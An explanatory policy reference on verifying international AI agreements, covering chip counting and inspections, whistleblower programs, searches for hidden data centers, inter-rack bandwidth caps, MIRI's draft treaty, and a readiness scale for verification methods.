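# Technical verification for international AI agreements: what is ready, what is not, and what to build first

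## What an AI agreement would have to check, and how readiness is judged

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to its terms. An agreement on artificial intelligence might cap the scale of the models that companies train, require safety tests before a model goes into wide use, or pause some kinds of development. The most likely parties, the United States and China, are rivals, and either would fall behind if it limited its development while the other secretly continued. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that verification could help such states detect violations, deter them, and demonstrate their own compliance.

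Some of the demand for verification tools now comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they do not want a pause but do want the option of one.

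The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, a Google vice president for AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces their statements. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) saved a copy of the list on the day of release, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August, and IFP, a US policy institute, also puts the count at over 1,300.

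### Why verification starts from chips

AI development uses data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses. Computing power is easier to track because the most capable models need thousands of specialized chips, housed in buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling, and very few firms can make those chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the process requires, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could in principle follow every new chip from the factory to its data center.

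Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the facilities it has identified house only 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with intelligence agencies should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

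The same chips can train AI models or run them, so a chip's location does not show what it is being used for. During training, chips process enormous quantities of data over weeks or months and adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a model's behavior. Running a model, called inference, uses those weights without changing them to answer a user's request. An agreement might restrict training but not inference, so that people could keep using existing models while nobody built stronger ones.

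In conventional training, machines must pool their results after every batch of data, which means constant heavy traffic between them, whereas inference yields a separate input and output for each request. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* show that limits on the bandwidth between chips can separate training from inference. This difference may become less clear. *If you can't trust then verify* describes newer training methods in which separate groups of machines exchange results only occasionally, and reinforcement learning, where a model learns from graded attempts at a task, involves a great deal of inference during training.

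### Two goals and three example claims

The most detailed account of what a verifier must establish is a working paper from RAND, the American research institute: Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They call the party showing that it complies the prover and the party checking the verifier. Under a mutual agreement each state is both. The prover declares which large computing clusters it owns and what workloads, or jobs, it has run on them. The verifier then has two goals:

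1. To confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules. A declaration may be false, or it may be truthful and still reveal a breach, as when a company openly lists training data that includes prohibited biological sequences.
2. To confirm that there are no undeclared uses. The prover might run extra work in a data center that the verifier knows about, or it might keep chips in a hidden one or scatter them over many small sites.

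If the verifier achieves both goals, no large-scale use can have broken the rules. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so a small deployment of a dangerous model could escape notice. Baker and colleagues also stress that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but would find a hidden data center only 20% of the time. A prover who wanted to cheat would build the hidden data center, so the real chance of detection would be 20%. Small violations of several kinds might also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall threshold.

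They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Three claims that a state might have to prove show how differently these goals can weigh.

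An AI agreement might require a verifier to check a claim such as "This cluster only ran models and trained none." The hardware engineering firm Amodo gives a similar claim as an example in *AI Verification is needed*. Because the claim is negative, checking a few jobs that look innocent will not establish it. The verifier has to account for nearly all of the cluster's working time, since a few unexplained weeks could conceal a training run. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), lists the lopsided burden of proof for negative claims among the field's main difficulties.

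**"This is the model that was tested."** A developer could submit a safer model for testing and then deploy a different one. The verifier therefore needs to check that the answers users receive come from the tested weights. It can do this by recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of recorded requests on the tested model and comparing the outputs. This check does not cover other models the developer may be running elsewhere.

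**"This training run stayed under a limit."** Proposals usually limit the total number of arithmetic operations, as does the US-China agreement drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The verifier can calculate this total from the model's design and the amount of training data, once it has confirmed both. But a prover could declare the first half of a run and finish the rest in secret, so checking the claim requires the search for undeclared computing as well as the declared records.

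Researchers disagree about how much detail the evidence needs. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that totals alone will not stop covert development. The number of operations in a training run and the split between training and inference don't show whether a permitted model is doing forbidden work, such as a covert influence campaign. Cankaya proposes that the prover keep evidence identifying every computation, so that the verifier could later check it against almost any rule, but asks readers whether this attempts too much. A more detailed record would also expose more information if it were stolen.

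### Showing compliance while keeping secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a state's security. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites this argument, but its economic model of AI agreements leaves the danger out of the cost of monitoring, which covers only the resources used. The conflict between openness and security is sharp in AI because a full record of a cluster's work would include model weights, training methods and customers' data, and a rival that copied the weights could run the model without paying to develop it. Cankaya therefore treats both parties as dangerous. In the worst case, the prover is a government colluding with all its companies to cheat, and the verifier is another government using inspection as a cover for theft.

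Baker and colleagues consider disclosing who owns chips and where they are less sensitive than disclosing how they are used, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more cautious and warns that even location or computing capacity could reveal strategically valuable information.

Most proposals handle sensitive records by letting a lot of information into a sealed system and very little out. In Cankaya's design, the prover keeps the records and the verifier receives only a hash of each, a short fingerprint that commits the prover to the contents without revealing them. The verifier later picks records at random, and the prover must load them into a secure evaluation environment, an isolated computer system that releases only an answer agreed in advance, such as "complies" or "does not comply".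 If the prover has altered a record since hashing it, the fingerprint no longer matches. This reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because each side must now make sure that the other has not tampered with the sealed system or with the device that made the fingerprints.

### How much detection is enough

A verifier does not have to make cheating impossible. Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, a party willing to cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Such a party holds back when

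*chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.*

Suppose that a state would lose three times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain by violating the agreement. Any chance of detection above one in three then makes the violation not worth the risk. The loss includes whatever the other parties would do in response, from sanctions to resuming their own development, so the weaker the penalties, the more reliably the technology has to detect violations. Deterrence can still fail if a state misjudges the odds or wants the prize more than its rivals supposed. With a detection chance just above one in three, that state would get away with the violation almost two times in three.

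This is why random checks are useful. If 1% of the recorded jobs break the rules, the chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. *If you can't trust then verify* gives the general rule that after *n* checks with no failures, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/*n* of the work breaks the rules. Ten thousand clean checks bring that limit below 0.03%, whatever the size of the data center. The arithmetic holds only for work that appears in the records, and only if each check detects any violation in the work it examines. Small percentages can still matter, since 1% of the work of a 100,000-chip cluster is equal to the full-time work of 1,000 chips.

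Real systems also raise false alarms. A fingerprint may fail to match because of a stray cosmic ray or a software fault. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as a breach. The parties would need to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches beyond it.

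Detection must also come early enough to act on. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the later the follower secretly restarts, the faster it catches up. It would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years in. Under the payoffs and costs Gan assumes, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth to at least one party after month 18.9. These figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a detection rate good enough in the first year may be too low in the third.

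### The readiness scale

An agreement deters cheating only if both sides believe that cheating could be detected, and a design document cannot give them that confidence. This reference adapts its five-stage scale, shown below, from technology readiness levels, the nine-step scale NASA developed to judge how close a technology is to use. The main change is a separate stage for resistance to attack, because verification equipment, unlike a spacecraft part, has to work in the hands of an owner who may want it to fail.

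| Stage | What exists | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design on paper | A described method | A published design specific enough for outsiders to criticize |
| 2. Component shown to work | One necessary part, such as a network tap | Published measurements of that part doing its job |
| 3. Combined pilot | The parts working together on real AI hardware to check a stated claim | Results from a complete trial, including errors and false alarms |
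| 4. Attacked pilot | A working trial system that an independent team has tried to defeat | The team's published results, including any attacks that succeeded |
| 5. In use under an agreement | A system on which states rely | A record of operation under an agreement in force |

A method is rated by the stage the whole system has reached, so one excellent component does not raise an untested system to stage 3. A pilot reaches stage 4 even if the attackers defeat it, so reaching that stage does not mean the method works. A negotiator would still learn more from the published defeat than from an untested success.

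Two current projects illustrate the middle stages. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA chips. A complete trial with published results would be evidence for stage 3. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. This meets stage 4's requirement for independence if the target is a complete working system rather than a single part.

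The scale grades evidence and does not predict dates. A design that exists only on paper but uses off-the-shelf parts could be ready sooner than a proven chip feature that must wait for a new generation of hardware. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates for checks built into hardware range from two years to never. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that many of the technologies they reviewed had yet to be built or stress-tested, and that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research made substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese, European and other researchers, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

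## Inspections, informants and intelligence

The methods that could start soonest need no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, employees can report violations, and intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites. Nuclear arms control has used all of these methods, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state that has decided to hide AI chips.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. In MIRI's *Summary* of that report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds checks for tampering and an audit of the site's security. It says that all this could start almost immediately, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear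 weapons treaty. With serial numbers and seals, both standard tools of arms control, an inspection could go like this:

1. Before the visit, the prover declares the number, model and serial number of the chips at each site. The verifier compares the list with the manufacturers' sales records and asks about any chip that was sold but never declared.
2. At the site, inspectors count the racks, then open servers picked at random and read the serial numbers. Anyone can copy a label, so they also run a short test program to confirm that the chips inside are real.
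3. They put numbered seals on the cabinets, which break if someone opens them, and point cameras at the exits. Chips fail often, and a prover could report working ones as broken and send them elsewhere. Inspectors therefore keep or destroy every chip that staff replace.
4. They come back at random times to check the seals and open a new sample of servers.

Suppose a site has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and the prover has emptied 250 of them to take away 2,000 chips. Inspectors who open 150 servers at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one empty case. Detection also depends on how often inspectors visit. If surprise visits average one a month, a violation that lasts three months has a 5% chance of falling between visits. If they average one every two months, the chance rises to 22%, and the cameras and seals have to catch what the visits miss.

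There may be too many sites to inspect. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to visit fairly small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Their preferred regime would first move AI chips into a limited number of monitored buildings.

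### Whistleblowers and interviews

The people who run AI chips often know what the chips are computing, which a chip count does not show. Baker and colleagues propose programs that encourage employees to report violations privately and within a narrow scope. For example, an engineer could tell the verifier about a forbidden training run without going to the press or revealing unrelated secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that employees could also confirm their employer's claims.

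Whistleblowing is harder under an international agreement because the whistleblower's own government may be the one cheating. It could treat the report as espionage even if its labor laws protect whistleblowers. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave details of the country's weapons program to a British newspaper. Israeli agents seized him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

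An agreement could oblige each state to make such reports legal, but a state that was already breaking the agreement might break that promise too. Reliable protection would have to come from outside the state: a reporting channel it cannot monitor, another country willing to take in the whistleblower and close family, and enough money to replace a lost career. Anonymity would be hard to keep in a small team, where a single detail may identify the source. It would help if inspectors needed a tip only to know where to look, and could gather the evidence themselves.

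Routine interviews could give whistleblowers some cover. If the verifier speaks privately to many employees each year, a meeting does not mark anyone as an informant. Interviewers can ask several engineers separately what a cluster was doing in a given week, then compare their answers with each other and with the declared records. They should choose whom to interview from payroll or door-access records, since a list supplied by the prover could leave out anyone who knows of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might eventually help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

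They rate whistleblower programs and interviews as relatively simple and precedented, and consider whistleblower programs ready to implement. They say it is unclear how effective either would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective.

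A simple calculation supports the more cautious view. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. That falls to about 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but each is ten times less likely to report it. A cheating state can reduce both the number of people who know and their likelihood of reporting by choosing loyal staff, telling them as little as possible and giving more of the work to AI agents.

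### Looking for undeclared data centers

Sales records are the natural place to start looking for hidden clusters. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to an owning company, of which 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million, which is a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. But smuggling makes the records less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 NVIDIA H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

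The chips also need electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How it compares with other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
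| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units on a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar equipment |

In one reported test, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Researchers at Epoch AI already map American data centers using satellite images, building permits and local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. They estimate a site's power from its cooling fans, though TechSpot reports that the estimate can be off by a factor of two.

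Electricity records can reveal a large load that stays nearly constant day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, and the verifier would need the utility's help, which a cheating state could block. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests adding public data on construction, hiring and water use. Most of the sources it lists for construction, power and water are American, so this would probably work better for monitoring the United States than China.

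All of these signs are weaker if the prover tries to hide the chips. It might put them inside a factory that already has cooling towers, or generate its own power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal chips under the sea, and says it is unclear whether such sites could reach the scale of frontier training. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

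How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would then take three days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would take eight years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The stricter draft would also require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s, and a cluster near that size is far too small for satellites to pick out.

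### What intelligence agencies can add

Intelligence agencies can search for every kind of violation without the other state's permission. They might recruit an engineer at a hidden site or intercept messages about buying equipment. Baker and colleagues advise caution because spying is more adversarial than the other methods, its effectiveness is unclear, and third parties cannot easily check the findings. Publishing proof might expose the informant or the intercepted channel, but other states may not act on an accusation without it.

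One claim is that agencies have counted covert military assets to within a median error of about 15%, but the origin of this figure is unclear. It is not a sound basis for planning unless we know which assets the agencies counted and how the true numbers later emerged.

Intelligence on nuclear weapons has a mixed record. A researcher writing in Good Authority says that large errors in nuclear assessments may be rare, but that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. In 1962, for example, the CIA gave no strategic warning that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles to Cuba. The Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* found that past US projections of China's arsenal varied considerably.

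Even if the 15% figure were right, its importance for chips would depend on what the agencies were counting. A 15% error in the world total of 20.2 million would be 3 million chips, enough for 30 clusters of 100,000. The same error in an estimate of the hidden stock alone would hardly matter, because an agency that found 85,000 of 100,000 secret chips would already have exposed the violation. The figure is also a median, so half of the estimates would have been further off.

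The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (quoted in a comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*). At today's world total, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The group says it remains very uncertain about covert projects, but its range fits Koopmanschap and Barten's view that sites of this size could stay hidden.

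### Can access replace technology?

Scher and Thiergart accept that many of the best technical solutions do not exist yet, but argue that more physical access can often replace them. For example, a chip that proves its own location needs a secret key that its owner cannot extract. Without such a chip, an inspector can check the location in person. Limiting the bandwidth between chips also requires access to the hardware but not to the code. If nothing else gives enough assurance, inspectors can have the machines switched off and check that they stay off, which is the last resort in Koopmanschap and Barten's regime.

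AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Companies already collect much of this material, and AI agents could help search it. Inspectors could enforce rules that cannot be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. The commentary argues that this would be enough to sustain a slowdown for years while states develop better tools.

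Inspections could make espionage easier. An inspector with access to a company's code could read all of it legally, whereas a spy takes risks to get fragments. AI Frontiers argues that inspections would change little because states can already steal companies' secrets by bribing staff, hacking networks or tampering with hardware, but this holds only as long as the companies' security stays poor.

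Stolen methods could weaken the agreement itself. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model, so a state could use what its inspectors learned to speed up a small hidden project. One participant in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* similarly says that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power does not.

AI Frontiers also argues that inspectors can check work logs today, since American and Russian inspectors were able to count each other's warheads for more than two decades. But reading a lab's code may teach inspectors how to build its systems, a risk that counting warheads does not carry. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, and trust each other not to use inspections to collect intelligence.

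Another weakness of whole-lab inspection is that it relies on monitoring systems run by the company. These may be good enough to catch a company deceiving its own government. In Cankaya's worst case, though, the government and its companies cheat together and could show false logs to inspectors, who cannot see what a server is computing by standing next to it.

Access is therefore a good substitute for technology for counting chips or keeping them in place, since this reveals little more than a site's location and size. It works poorly for checking what the chips compute, because the prover must then either reveal its most valuable secrets to a rival or use equipment that can examine those secrets without disclosing them.

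Chip inspections, whistleblower programs and interviews are at stage 1 on the readiness scale. Scher and Thiergart, as well as Baker and colleagues, have described how they could work. START shows that rivals can accept inspectors, but its record does not show how many missing chips an inspection would find. A rehearsal at a working data center, with published error rates, could move inspections to stage 3. The search for hidden data centers is at stage 2, based on Clymer's classifier results. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but outsiders have no published results to rate them by.

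## The smallest system that existing equipment could support

Inspectors who can count chips but cannot see what the chips compute can still check compliance with some rules, provided the prover arranges its chips so that the forbidden work is impractical. Most of the equipment they would need is already on sale: seals, cameras, ordinary network cables, and meters that measure how much data passes through a cable. A minimum system could have five steps. States could omit steps 3 and 4 if their agreement does not need them, but they could not omit the inspections.

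| Step | What happens | Rule it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare and count | The prover lists its AI chips and the verifier checks the list | A limit on how many chips a state owns |
| 2. Gather | The prover moves its chips into known buildings | A ban on large clusters elsewhere, or a complete shutdown |
| 3. Disconnect | Staff remove the fast cables between racks and leave slower ones | A ban on very large training runs of the conventional kind |
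| 4. Cap traffic | A device on each rack's remaining cable limits the data passing through | The same ban with a wider margin |
| 5. Inspect at random | Inspectors arrive without notice and check seals, cables and meters | No new rule, but a reason to believe the other steps |

For a state with few chips, the count alone can be enough to show that it could not finish a run of 10²⁷ operations within a year. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a run would take about 80,000 H100s a full year. The two main parties own far more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about a million H100-equivalents.

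### Disconnecting the racks

AI chips sit in racks, cabinets that each have roughly the computing power of 100 H100s. A dense copper backplane joins the chips inside a rack and would be hard to alter. The cables between racks are easier to reach, and large training runs depend on them. Joshua Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, suggests replacing these cables with connections at ordinary internet speeds, about 100 megabytes a second. Clymer thinks governments could do this securely with a year to prepare.

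Clymer gives the speed of the existing cables as about 400 gigabytes a second, which is probably a slip for 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes. A rack has many such links. NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* describes a current rack with 800 gigabits a second for each of its 72 chips, and NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* lists 18 trays in the rack with four network adapters each. Together, the adapters can carry 7.2 terabytes a second. Replacing them with a single connection of 100 megabytes a second would cut that by a factor of 72,000.

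Scher and Thiergart calculated how much communication training needs, using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on groups of 128 H100s, with each group processing its own share of the data. After every batch, each group had to send a proposed correction to every weight and receive the average of all the groups' corrections. This required moving about 810 gigabytes in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. At 100 megabytes a second, one exchange would take more than two hours, and the training run would be about 1,300 times slower.

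The chips inside each rack can still train together. At the rate assumed above, an isolated rack of 100 H100s would need eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations but less than ten months to reach 10²⁴. Disconnecting racks can therefore support a ban on conventional runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, but a limit of 10²⁴ would need additional measures. Newer racks hold more computing power, which shortens both times.

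### How tight a cap on traffic can be

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of a few characters each, which take up very little space. A rack that only answers users can therefore manage with a much slower connection than 100 megabytes a second. Clymer proposes a cap of 100 kilobytes a second on what enters each rack and the same on what leaves it, based on Google's workload:

- Google's models processed 480 trillion tokens a month. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so that is 185 million tokens a second.
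- Clymer puts Google's computing power in late 2025 at 3 million H100-equivalents, which would fill 30,000 racks.
- Each rack therefore handled about 6,200 tokens a second on average. At three to four bytes per token, that is roughly 20 to 25 kilobytes.

The intermediate figure of 12 billion tokens per rack per second in Clymer's post is a mistake, but the final figure of 20 kilobytes is about right, so the proposed cap is four or five times the average load. The post's summary table gives the cap in kilobits rather than kilobytes, which would make it an eighth as large and too small even for the average load.

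Scher and Thiergart calculate almost the same cap in a different way. From the speeds Meta published, they estimate that 128 H100s can read at most 40,000 tokens a second, or 85 kilobytes a second if each token is sent as a 17-bit number. Training the same model conventionally takes about 1.5 million times as much communication. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes a second, at which one exchange of corrections would take 75 days.

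Both calculations need updating before anyone writes a number into an agreement. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, dates the figure of 480 trillion tokens a month to May 2025 and reports that it had risen to more than 3.2 quadrillion a year later. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, not 3 million. With these figures, the average load per rack is about 25,000 tokens, or 75 to 100 kilobytes, a second, which is nearly the whole cap.

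The true load could be lower, since Google has presumably added chips since Epoch AI made its estimate. But the load on the racks that serve users is more likely to be higher, because many racks do not serve users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users. If Google did the same, each serving rack would carry about twice the average load, and more at busy times of day. Sending tokens as compact numbers instead of text would free some capacity.

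Negotiators could also raise the cap. At 1 megabyte a second, ten times Clymer's figure, each exchange for a model like Llama would still take nine days. But some training needs little communication and could continue under such caps. Clymer concludes that caps alone might hardly slow AI development.

A cap this low also slows permitted work. Loading Llama onto a rack at 125 kilobytes a second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch with slow and fast settings, whose position inspectors and cameras can see. Operators could set it to fast perhaps once every 48 hours, and the verifier would need a separate check on what passes through while it is on that setting.

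Images are another difficulty, since a one-megabyte image would use up ten seconds of a rack's outgoing data allowance. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most racks to text and overseeing the rest more closely. Users would notice this limit. Pichai says that people have generated more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models.

The cap also has to cover every route out of the rack. A hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could send about 500 megabits a second, 500 times Scher and Thiergart's limit, so they suggest enclosing each group of chips in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

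The limiter is the one part that states cannot simply buy. Ordinary Ethernet links usually carry at least a gigabit a second, a thousand times too much, and the prover could lift a limit set in its own software. Both sides would also have to trust the device. Clymer expects a secure limiter to take about a year, while Scher and Thiergart say less than two years. A gateway that both sides could also trust to record the traffic still exists only as a schematic design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

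### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows what a complete treaty of this coarse kind might look like. Its authors, four researchers at MIRI, want to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities while letting people go on using existing models. The draft sorts training runs by the total number of operations:

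| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban starts slightly below the level of leading models in August 2025. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3. The draft estimates that 50 to 100 models were already above the threshold by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them but not develop them much further.

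Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Each state would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

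Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. According to the draft, the parties could locate them within days or weeks, but gathering smaller clusters could take longer because the declared sites may not have enough room. The smallest clusters are also hard to find, so the 120-day deadline looks optimistic.

At the declared sites, the technical body could use inspectors, cameras and power meters, and could limit the bandwidth between chips. Any chips it could not verify with these methods would have to stay switched off, as in Koopmanschap and Barten's regime. This rule allows the agreement to start before better technology exists, because the prover loses the use of any chips that cannot be verified. That loss could be enormous if the parties disagreed about how much assurance is enough.

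Similar arrangements exist in nuclear inspection on a smaller scale. According to the draft's commentary, the International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. The commentary also cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh large vehicles leaving a missile plant, and X-ray some of them, without entering the plant. A traffic cap likewise checks what crosses a boundary without inspecting what is inside it.

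The draft needs more than coarse checks wherever it permits training. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to show inspectors all their code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The draft would also ban research into more efficient algorithms, because the computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could reach a level of ability that now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Counting chips and measuring traffic would not reveal this research, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside high-risk organizations.

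The physical restrictions are also easy to reverse, since a state that left the agreement could reconnect its racks quickly. Scher and Thiergart count this as both an advantage and a weakness. Reversibility makes the agreement easier to join and lets the parties relax the rules if large training runs become safe, but it leaves the other parties little time to respond to a withdrawal. Destroying the chips and closing the factories might extend that time to a decade or more, according to the draft. The draft keeps the chips because of the benefits of using existing models.

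### What coarse checks cannot show

With all five steps in place, a verifier knows where the declared chips are, whether they are on, and how much data moves between racks. It does not know what the permitted work is for, because a rack that answers customers' questions produces much the same traffic as one that writes code for the developer's next model.

This gap has become more important since MIRI drafted its agreement. The draft says that in August 2025 it was not obvious that using existing models could substantially speed up AI development. By May 2026, Google's internal developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March, according to Pichai. If models do much of the research, a rule that stops training but leaves their use unchecked lets that research continue.

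The verifier would also miss small training runs. An isolated rack of 100 H100s, declared as only serving users, could reach 10²³ operations in about a month. That is the draft's limit for further training of older models. Outside the declared sites, according to the draft, 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The draft treats the smaller runs as acceptable because they are probably harmless, but that depends on algorithms not improving much.

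### Which agreements these checks could serve

A complete shutdown is the easiest rule to check because switched-off chips use almost no power. A halt to training that lets people keep using existing models is harder to check, but disconnecting racks and capping traffic would at least rule out large conventional runs. The same steps could support a permanent ceiling on very large runs. With a higher ceiling, a violation requires more chips, so a few hidden or misused racks matter less.

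These checks would not work well for an agreement that permits large training runs under conditions such as leaving out certain data or passing safety tests along the way. The prover would need its fast cables for the permitted run, and the amount of traffic would not show whether it was keeping to the conditions. The amount of traffic also would not show whether the prover was following rules on use, such as a ban on letting models do AI research, even if the racks stayed disconnected.

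*Verification for International AI Governance* is more pessimistic about what is possible now. It says that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, but that rules on data center computations are unverifiable today and would take about five years of serious effort to make verifiable. The Oxford report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology, but much of the difference comes from what each system has to do. The report looks for methods that can enforce detailed rules even on secret military work, whereas a shutdown does not require anyone to examine a computation. A ceiling on training falls between the two, and the report's rating is a good reason not to rely on traffic caps alone.

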